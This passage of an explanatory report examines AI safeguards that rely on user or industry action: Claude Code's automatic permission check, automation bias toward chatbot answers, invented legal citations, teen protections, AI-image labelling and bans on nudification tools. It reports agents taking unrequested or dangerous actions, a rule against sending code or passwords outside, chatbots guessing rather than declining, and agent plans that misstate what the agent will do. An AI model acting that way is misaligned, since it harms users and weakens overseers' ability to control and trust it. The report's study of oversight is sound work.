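The middle row of the table shows a risk of combining an automatic check with human judgement. The check referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped every unrequested action, but also three of the eleven actions the user wanted.

Rules set in advance did worst. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they had not requested. Yan recruited some of this group later, so not everyone was assigned to it at random, and the comparison is less secure than the one between the other two groups. Participants felt equally in control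 under all three systems, so a designer could not have used their satisfaction to work out which system protected them.

### The new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 9to5Mac, 2026). Routine actions now go ahead without a prompt. When the check blocks an action, Claude tries a safer route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session it goes back to asking for approval. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that auto mode stayed optional at first for large companies and for customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, to give their administrators time to review it. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in both the terminal and the code editor VS Code,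 according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

The change turns a measure that depended on users' behaviour into something close to an engineering fix. The check now works even if users read nothing, and auto mode ignores the very broad rules that many of them had written. But those rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

Like Google's two-step login, the new default mainly affects people who had not made a choice. Those who had already picked another starting mode might get one message asking whether they wanted to switch, and Anthropic did not change any default that a user or administrator had fixed. So the users who had turned off all the prompts, and were running the greatest risk, were the most likely to keep their settings. Before the change, prompts appeared in only about three-quarters of sessions. If users caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in those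 sessions, and dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, the prompts were stopping about a tenth of all dangerous commands (0.75 × 0.136).

A user who trusts the check may hand over riskier work and leave the agent running for longer, which would be a form of risk compensation. By Anthropic's own figures, the testers missed 86.4 per cent of the planted commands and the check missed 11.0 per cent, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before the check let through as many as the testers did. That margin applies to obvious dangers, and it could be small or nonexistent on tasks like those of Ji and colleagues.

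In late October Anthropic began to extend the automatic check to most of its other Claude apps on the same plans. There is less evidence for this step, because the published comparisons between people and the check cover only Claude Code. Many people who use the other apps are not programmers, and the actions an assistant asks them to approve, such as sending an email or deleting a document, are easier to understand than a line of code. Yan's participants were people like this, and they stopped more than half of the actions they should have stopped. It is unclear whether they would still do so after hundreds of prompts.

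### Which decisions to leave with people

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves when an agent works on systems that customers depend on. Many developers and regulators take a similar view: a person should decide at a few fixed points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and hard to reverse the action is, and an agent that proves reliable can be given more freedom. Singapore's official guidance on agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond the limits the user has set.

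One reason to keep people involved is that no automated check can determine for certain what the user wants. Software can detect that a command will delete a folder, but not whether the owner still needs it. Participants in the experiments in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were happy to let an agent look things up and change settings, but insisted on making important decisions themselves, especially financial ones that would be hard to undo. Developers set similar limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra powers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical or security-sensitive code.

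Supervision can also improve results. In 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when they supervised an agent. But they tended to watch the agent's chosen path and overlook the rest of the page.

Showing people fewer prompts is not enough to make them answer well. Yan's participants who saw 10 prompts stopped no more than those who saw 18. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure somebody, were more likely than other developers to approve actions without close review for six of seven kinds of action. Even people who try to check can fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw agents on several tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They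 were about equally confident whether or not they had found the problem.

The few remaining prompts therefore have to be better than the many they replace. A prompt could state the consequence in ordinary words, as Yan's did, or show exactly what would change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action without scrutiny, although this may be because careful people do both. A prompt could also require more than a click. The Shanghai hospital's software stopped far more prescriptions when doctors had to write down a reason for keeping them than when it only reminded them. Asking users to approve a whole plan instead of each command makes the questions fewer and clearer, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide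 to what it will do, which it may not be.

Someone also has to decide which actions need the user's approval. If an automatic check decides, the user never sees the dangerous actions that it mistakes for safe ones. A fixed rule avoids this for the cases it covers. For example, Anthropic's rule for auto mode is that the check should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Like the seat-belt interlocks in 1974 cars, this rule will annoy people who have good reasons for what they are doing, but they will encounter it far less often.

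Willison would rather limit what the agent can reach, so that a mistake cannot do much damage. This is equivalent to removing the hazard, and once in place it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. Anthropic, which offers an isolated environment of this kind, calls it safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure it for each new ability and the isolation breaks down when a task needs the wider network. That is a lot of work for a person working alone, but a company has to do it only once for all its staff. Companies can already impose such settings centrally. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees this way.

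## Leaving chatbot users to protect themselves

An employer can limit which files a coding agent can reach, but not what people believe after reading a chatbot's answer. Most chatbot companies instead rely on a notice like the one under ChatGPT's message box, which reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." To follow that instruction, users have to notice that a particular claim may be wrong, have time to check it, and have another source that can settle the question.

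The losses at each step multiply, as they do with contraceptives or chlorine tablets. Suppose a user suspects half of the wrong claims she reads, checks half of those, and finds a reliable source four times out of five. She will catch one wrong claim in five (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but recent experiments suggest that most people fail at the first step, which is to suspect that a claim is wrong.

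### Why wrong answers get through

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms that researchers found in aviation and similar work: people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and they acted on its advice when it was wrong. The report also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people used AI to label data. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes if a correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

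Shaw and Nave tested how people use a chatbot on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people's first thought is ten. In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

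People working alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and, when they did, followed its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. They were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than the people working alone, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

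Relying on a chatbot is often sensible. By these figures, people with the chatbot would have done better overall than people without it if it had been right more than about 36 per cent of the time. A good chatbot is right far more often than that on most questions, so trusting it usually works, and users get little practice in spotting its mistakes.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether the habit would remain without the benefit. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose an AI model that was nearly always wrong about them. Participants could always decline to answer. The table shows one of the experiments, in which some participants won ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong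 one.

| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

Without AI, people knew that they knew little, but with it they almost stopped saying so and became more confident and less accurate. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it now often does in search engines, and again hardly anyone declined to answer. These results describe what people do when a chatbot is wrong, but they do not measure how often that happens. Marcoccia and colleagues also tested three leading models, all of which failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

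Lack of time seems to explain little of why people follow a chatbot's wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants given only 30 seconds per puzzle solved fewer puzzles than those with unlimited time, but they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often (72 per cent versus 75 per cent).

### What users say and do

People say they check more than these experiments suggest. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 said they never checked its answers and only 14 said they always did. The other 95 per cent said they checked sometimes, usually by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources, but "sometimes" could mean one answer in two or one in a hundred. About four-fifths had come across a false answer in the previous month, so most users already know that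 chatbots make mistakes.

Users who check a chatbot's answers do not always check them well. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 per cent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet many still relied too much on the chatbot. Some asked the same chatbot to confirm its own answer. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. Developers who make a chatbot friendlier may therefore make its mistakes harder to notice. They may also make it less accurate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs.

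In records of real conversations, people checked a chatbot's work less when it looked finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January. Claude produced something such as a document or code in about an eighth of them. Users in those conversations gave more detailed instructions, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, and the share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower. Anthropic could not count checks made outside the chat, such as running the code or showing the document to a colleague.

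Lack of knowledge may stop users from checking a chatbot's answers more than lack of time does. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* reports interviews with 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses, most of them daily users. About half described checking Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or another person. The obstacle they named most often was not knowing enough about the subject to judge the answer, though Anthropic had expected them to complain about time. This weakens the advice to check answers, because people often turn to chatbots for help with the subjects they know least about. Users' own knowledge may also fade as they rely on AI. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians were about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI.

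### Court cases that never existed

Lawyers have a professional duty to check a chatbot's work, and they can usually confirm within minutes that a ruling exists by searching a legal database. Yet in 2026 a Louisiana lawyer filed a document containing seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings he cited or misrepresented them. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk had already found invented quotations in his first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course about using AI.

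Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database is certainly incomplete, because courts miss many fabrications, do not always mention those they spot, and in most state trials do not publish their decisions where Charlotin could find them, as the Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out. People representing themselves account for 60 per cent of the American cases, according to an analysis cited in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Many of them have no access to a legal database and no training in using one.

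The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The fall may be smaller than this, because he finds many cases late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly counts go by decision date, the database now has about 944 cases from before 2026 (2,334 − 1,390), so Charlotin has since added more than 200 older ones.

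Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, better technology reduced the problem after two years of embarrassing headlines and fines had not. The evidence cannot fully separate the effect of better models from that of stricter courts, since both changes happened at the same time, and Charlotin also offers his own reference checker. He does not think the problem is large relative to the courts' workload.

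Fake citations in scientific papers show what happens when people keep using old models and don't check the output. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, which found 4,046 references to studies that do not exist. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit and had studied AI for 15 years, told CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that an AI tool had put a fake reference into one of his own papers. The reference got past several rounds of review before an editor noticed it.

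The newest models almost never invent academic references, according to an analysis described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Journals and courts could also catch fake references automatically, as Topaz's team did by looking up each title in four databases. In the analysis that Legal Reader cites, 53 per cent of the errors in court documents were invented cases, which a lookup could catch, but 26 per cent were false descriptions of real cases. Finding those requires somebody, or some better tool, to read the ruling.

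### How often a chatbot guesses

Developers largely determine how much checking their users need to do. A chatbot that cannot answer a question correctly can say so, which warns the user, or give a wrong answer that looks like its other answers. In autumn 2026 tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to 4 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 59 per cent.

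Suppose two chatbots can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59 per cent of the other 30 and gives about 18 wrong answers. The second guesses on 4 per cent and gives about one. A user of the first would have to find the 18 wrong answers among 88, and a user of the second would have to find one among 71. The second user would also know which 29 questions to look up elsewhere.

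The 59 per cent is the share of wrong answers among the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra does not get right, so its overall error rate also depends on how many it does get right. A model that answers 97 questions in 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest makes fewer errors (1.8) than one that answers 50 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4 per cent of the rest (2.0). The firm's questions are also harder than most of what people ask, and everyday chatbots can often search the web. The measure does not cover other common errors, such as misreading a document the user has supplied. It does show that leading developers' models differ widely in how often they decline to answer when they would otherwise guess, and users cannot change that by being careful.

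### Labels, courses and pauses

The notice under the chat window is the easiest remedy to provide and probably the weakest, because it is the same under every answer and doesn't help users work out which ones to doubt. Warren and colleagues tested more specific signals. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. Some screenshots also marked the chatbot's confidence as high or low, and some showed icons for its sources.

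Warren and colleagues marked answers at random as high or low confidence and had people rate their accuracy on a five-point scale. Answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, so people could barely tell them apart. The marks changed ratings by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. Because the marks were random, the experiment cannot show what accurate marks would do, and it measured people's opinions, not whether they went on to check the answers. But if marking an answer as low rather than high confidence lowers its rating by only 0.15 points, a general warning is unlikely to do much.

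Labels can also mislead users. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought that "high confidence" meant the chatbot had already verified its answer, so she would not need to check it. Interviewees liked having sources, but one admitted she would not open them if she was in a hurry, and another had followed links to websites that did not exist. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that chatbot users can check a claim much more easily than users of older decision software could, for example by searching online. It also cites research in which an AI system's explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong recommendations.

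There is little evidence for AI-literacy courses. Bengio and colleagues conclude that their usefulness depends heavily on the task and the people taught, and that people often hand work to AI because it is convenient. Courses can teach users that chatbots make mistakes, but most users in the survey had already seen some. Employees who had just taken a security course were no better at spotting phishing emails, and lessons about chatbots face much the same problem. People may learn more from making a mistake themselves. Anthropic's interviews included 18 accounts of missing an error that Claude had made, and half of the people involved said they had changed how they worked, for instance by making Claude quote its source before giving advice.

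Financial incentives help a little. Among Marcoccia and colleagues' participants with access to AI, the ten-cent stakes raised correct answers from 10 to 17 per cent, partly because people consulted the AI less often. Shaw and Nave went further in their third experiment, with 450 people. They paid half of the participants for correct answers and told that half after each puzzle whether they had been right.

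| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Solved when the chatbot was right | 69% | 81% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20% | 42% |

Payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, but people still followed most wrong answers and did worse with a faulty chatbot than without one. The remedy would also be hard to use outside a laboratory, because immediate feedback requires somebody who already knows the right answer, in which case the user would not need the chatbot.

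Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants who were choosing ingredients for meals. People had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's advice and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoyed hard thinking benefited more. Anthropic offers an add-on that makes Claude suggest pauses for checking during complex tasks, but has so far reported only that early tests with a few companies look encouraging.

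Pauses also take time when the chatbot is right. If one answer in 50 is wrong and each pause lasts 30 seconds, the user spends 25 minutes pausing for every wrong answer, and will still miss some errors. That could be worth it for a drug dose but not for a recipe. A company that adds pauses to every answer also risks losing customers to one that does not. Car dealers similarly complained that the interlock hurt sales.

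### What European law expects of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, makes some of this checking a legal duty. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take steps to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough for their work. This requirement does not cover people who use a chatbot at home.

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, ignore their output and stop them. The article lists automation bias as a danger the overseer should remain aware of. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features,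 at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act's oversight rules for systems such as hiring software were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed replacing companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage training. Neither change would make the overseer's task easier.

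Critics object that such rules give people a job they do badly. Knowing about automation bias does not remove it, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands the company planted, even though they knew they were being evaluated. Adding a second overseer may not help much. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted 80 per cent of a system's mistakes. If two people each did so independently, both would accept 64 per cent of the mistakes, and the share would be higher if they tended to make the same kinds of mistake. An overseer who fails may also take the blame for a fault the maker could have fixed.

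The rules can reasonably be defended. Some decisions need a person who can hear an appeal or stop a system that has plainly gone wrong, and the duty to make this possible falls on the maker, who can change the design. An overseer with time, expertise and access to the original documents is also in a better position than somebody glancing at a chatbot's answer. But a company can appoint an overseer without knowing whether that person catches anything. Bengio and colleagues mention that companies could find out by occasionally testing staff with deliberate errors, much as employers do with fake phishing emails. A rule requiring companies to publish the share of errors their overseers caught would be harder to satisfy without effective oversight.

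### Protections that parents must switch on

Children can't easily check a chatbot, so companies ask their parents to help. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. To use the controls, a parent and a teenager must link their accounts, with one sending an invitation and the other accepting it. The teenager then gets stricter limits on content. The parent can set quiet hours, switch off features such as voice and image generation, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

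The controls work only if the parent knows they exist, the teenager agrees, and both leave the link in place. A teenager can also avoid them by opening a second account or using a rival chatbot.

No chatbot company seems to have published how many families use parental controls. As a rough guide from social media, the head of Snap told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their Snapchat accounts to a parent's, out of roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2 per cent. The families who link accounts may also be those who already talk about what their children do online, in which case the controls would miss many of the children most at risk.

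Automatic age estimation does not depend on parents. In January 2026 OpenAI began using signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active to estimate whether the owner is under 18. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies the stricter limits by default. Adults placed under these limits can restore full access by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

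The main drawback of age detection is that it makes errors in both directions. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are under 18, and its system recognises 90 per cent of the minors but mistakes 5 per cent of the adults for minors. It would protect 9 million minors and miss 1 million. It would also restrict 4.5 million adults, a third of everyone it restricted. Unless the company improves the system, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that good software for estimating age from faces was wrong by about three years on average, so it cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

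The other objection is privacy. A company has to analyse how all its users behave to find the minors, and some adults must then hand over a photograph or an identity document. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers had broken into a customer support contractor and might have taken images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent the images to appeal against a decision about their age. Parental controls collect less data from people outside the family, but a parent may learn from an alert something that a teenager had good reason to hide.

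Even with the error rates above, automatic age estimation would cover 90 per cent of minors on the service, while parental controls that did only as well as Snapchat's would cover 2 per cent. The stricter limits still have to work once they are on, and a teenager can still go to a chatbot whose maker does not estimate age.

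## Safeguards that many AI developers have to adopt

Age limits on one chatbot protect teenagers well only if most other popular chatbots have them too. Many AI safeguards depend on other companies in this way, including some that already work. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger reasons to use them. They considered the science of safeguards against child abuse images and faked nudes comparatively mature. They said the main obstacles were a lack of common standards, slow adoption and how easily people can remove safeguards.

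This was an expert judgement, and the participants did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. Other researchers have directly measured the adoption of one safeguard, marks that identify AI-generated pictures and videos.

### From the image generator to the viewer

Suppose somebody uses AI to make a realistic picture of a flooded city and posts it as news. Viewers will learn that it is fake only if four groups do their part.

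| Step | Who has to act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the picture | The company that runs the image generator | It adds no mark, or one that others do not look for |
| Keep the mark | Makers of editing software, and everyone who passes the picture on | A screenshot or a re-saved copy loses it |
| Read the mark and show a label | The social media platform | It misses the mark, or hides the label in the post's description |
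| Notice and understand the label | The viewer | She scrolls past, or assumes that anything without a label is real |

Companies mark pictures in two main ways. One is to store information about the picture, called metadata, in the same file. The best-known standard for this is Content Credentials, published by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that creates or edits a file records what it did and adds a digital signature, which becomes invalid if anyone later alters the record. But anyone can delete the whole record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it, and that viewers can't infer from missing credentials whether a picture was made with AI.

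The other method is a watermark, an invisible pattern in the picture itself that software can detect. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that several companies had begun to share Google's version, SynthID, by May 2026. A watermark usually stays with the picture when the metadata is lost, so it depends less on the people who handle it between its creator and its viewers.

Even a perfect mark only records where a file came from, which *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses is not proof of authenticity. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood from ten years ago could have flawless credentials but be shared with a false caption.

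### How often the chain held

In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-made pictures or videos on five platforms. All five companies had promised to label such content, but they labelled only 169 of the posts (33 per cent). According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a second test in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 15 out of 105. One apparent cause was that Instagram's owner, Meta, was not adding Content Credentials to files from its own AI website, although it sits on the steering committee of the group that promotes them.

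A broader test followed in September. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. The results for some of the tools show where the chain broke:

| AI tool | Marks in its files | Uploads labelled |
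|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Content Credentials and SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| Grok, the chatbot built into X | Content Credentials | 6 of 7 |
| OpenAI's tools | Content Credentials, and SynthID in the picture | 4 of 7 |
| Kling and HappyHorse | A metadata mark used in China, and a visible watermark | 4 of 11 |
| Luma | A visible watermark only | 2 of 7 |

TikTok and YouTube both say they read Content Credentials, but neither labelled the OpenAI files, which contained them. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) reports that YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI in March, so labelling that works once can fail later. X labelled files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and the video company Runway, but none from the other six tools.

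Instagram had improved a great deal, labelling 14 of its 17 uploads. It labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, whereas in March it had labelled 14 per cent of content from the same companies. Five files is a tiny sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain that difference. Many of the labels are hard to see, however. In a larger set of posts collected by Rijsbosch and colleagues, only 60 per cent of Instagram's AI labels appeared directly on the post. The rest were in the description, one or two clicks away. If the same share held for the test uploads, about half of them would have carried a label visible while scrolling (0.82 × 0.60).

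When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, most of the metadata was gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for had survived. A labelled video that somebody saves and posts on another platform may therefore lack the metadata that got it labelled.

The tests used fresh files with their marks intact. To study ordinary use, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "police" turned up 43 deepfakes, meaning fakes that could pass for genuine pictures or videos. Only 14 of these, or 33 per cent, had a label from the platform. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 20 to 47 per cent. The figure may also be too high, because the researchers counted a post as fake only when they saw clear signs, and probably missed the best fakes. Deepfakes in the sample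 had typically reached 160,000 viewers.

Most of the gap between 61 and 33 per cent probably arises before the upload. People who want to deceive can delete the metadata or choose a tool that adds none. Burglars can similarly avoid leaving fingerprints by wearing gloves, but the police still find fingerprints useful because many burglars do not bother.

### What labels do to viewers

Experiments on whether labels help have had mixed results. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies in which labels made people more aware that a picture was AI-generated and helped against misinformation. Others found that a fake can still influence people who have seen a warning about it, and that labels can make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI pictures and make unlabelled fakes more believable.

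Labels can make viewers trust unlabelled fakes more, which matters most when platforms label only some of the fakes. As an invented example, suppose platforms label a third of them, and each label lowers belief in a fake by 30 points on a 100-point scale. If viewers then trust every unlabelled fake 15 points more, the labels achieve nothing overall (33 × 30 is about the same as 67 × 15). If platforms labelled nine out of ten, belief in the remaining fakes would have to rise by 270 points to cancel the benefit, which is impossible. Labels are therefore somewhat like a threshold measure, in that labelling a few fakes could do harm but labelling nearly all of them very probably does good.

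Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has suggested concentrating on "fingerprinting real media" instead. Cameras would sign photographs as they take them. By late 2025 most major camera manufacturers supported Content Credentials, according to *Dream machine*. Marking fakes requires every image generator to take part, including those that deceivers prefer, but a newspaper that signs its own photographs protects them even if nobody else signs theirs. However, most honest pictures will have no signature for years, and viewers might wrongly distrust them. The scheme also relies on platforms to display the signature and on viewers to look for it.

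### The law in Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. China's measures, summarised in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), took effect on 1 September 2025 and also cover companies further along the supply chain.

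| Step | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the file | Required | Required, in the file's metadata |
| Show a visible label | Required when organisations or professionals publish deepfakes, and for some AI-written text | Required for specified kinds of content |
| Keep the mark | Official election guidelines recommend that platforms keep labels on content that users share | Malicious removal, alteration or hiding of labels is illegal |
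| Label content on platforms | A recommended way for the largest platforms to reduce risks under another law, the Digital Services Act | Platforms that distribute such content have legal duties |

The maximum European fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Hamit (2026) in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*. The EU exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this exemption may cover a large share of those who post AI pictures on social media, which leaves the platforms to do most of the labelling. Companies that break China's measures may face penalties under other laws, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026).

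The EU also published a voluntary code that gives companies a recognised way to comply. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. The list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not X or xAI, which developed Grok. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

It is too early to measure what the European duty has achieved, because the September test took place during the transition period. The test does show one problem with separate national rules. Kling and HappyHorse had marked their files using the Chinese method, but platforms serving Europeans mostly ignored the marks because they were looking for different ones.

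### Keeping abuse out of AI models

AI companies train image models on enormous collections of pictures from the web, and researchers have found illegal abuse material in some widely used collections. Developers can filter this material out before training, and users and potential victims do not have to change their behaviour for this to work. Developers can also easily share their filters. The participants in Singapore said competitors have every reason to cooperate on this, because no company gains from having such material in its data.

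Filtering only abuse images out of the training data may not be enough, because a model can combine what it learned from innocent pictures with what it learned from adult ones. A filter adopted today also does not change a model that people have already downloaded.

"Nudification" is the use of AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude without their consent. A developer can remove much of the relevant training material, train the model to refuse, and check requests and finished pictures. A general-purpose service that neglects these steps can do great harm within days. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, or roughly 190 a minute. X announced restrictions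 in January.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual nude images of identifiable people or child abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the ban extends beyond specialist sites to systems from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images. Under the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a company may still sell a system that has adequate technical safeguards.

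On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten nudification sites most visited from the EU were still online, according to an analysis by Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Green members of the European Parliament, reports that the ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The testers uploaded a realistic picture of a person who did not exist. None of the sites refused it, and five supplied a nude for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick.

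The EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes has been in force for only one day, which is too short to judge it, but enforcement will be uneven. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Owners of sites that make these images will not comply voluntarily, because the images are their whole business.

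However, the sites need help from companies that have other business to protect. All ten use Cloudflare, eight let visitors log in with a Google account, and at least five accept payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. If those companies refused to serve them, the sites would be much harder to run, even if their owners never cooperated with a regulator. The European Commission has started to put pressure on such intermediaries by asking Google, Apple and Meta what they do to stop the spread of nudification apps. Indicator reported in September that Meta had let a network of identifiable advertisers run thousands of adverts for faked nudes.

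### Models that anyone can download

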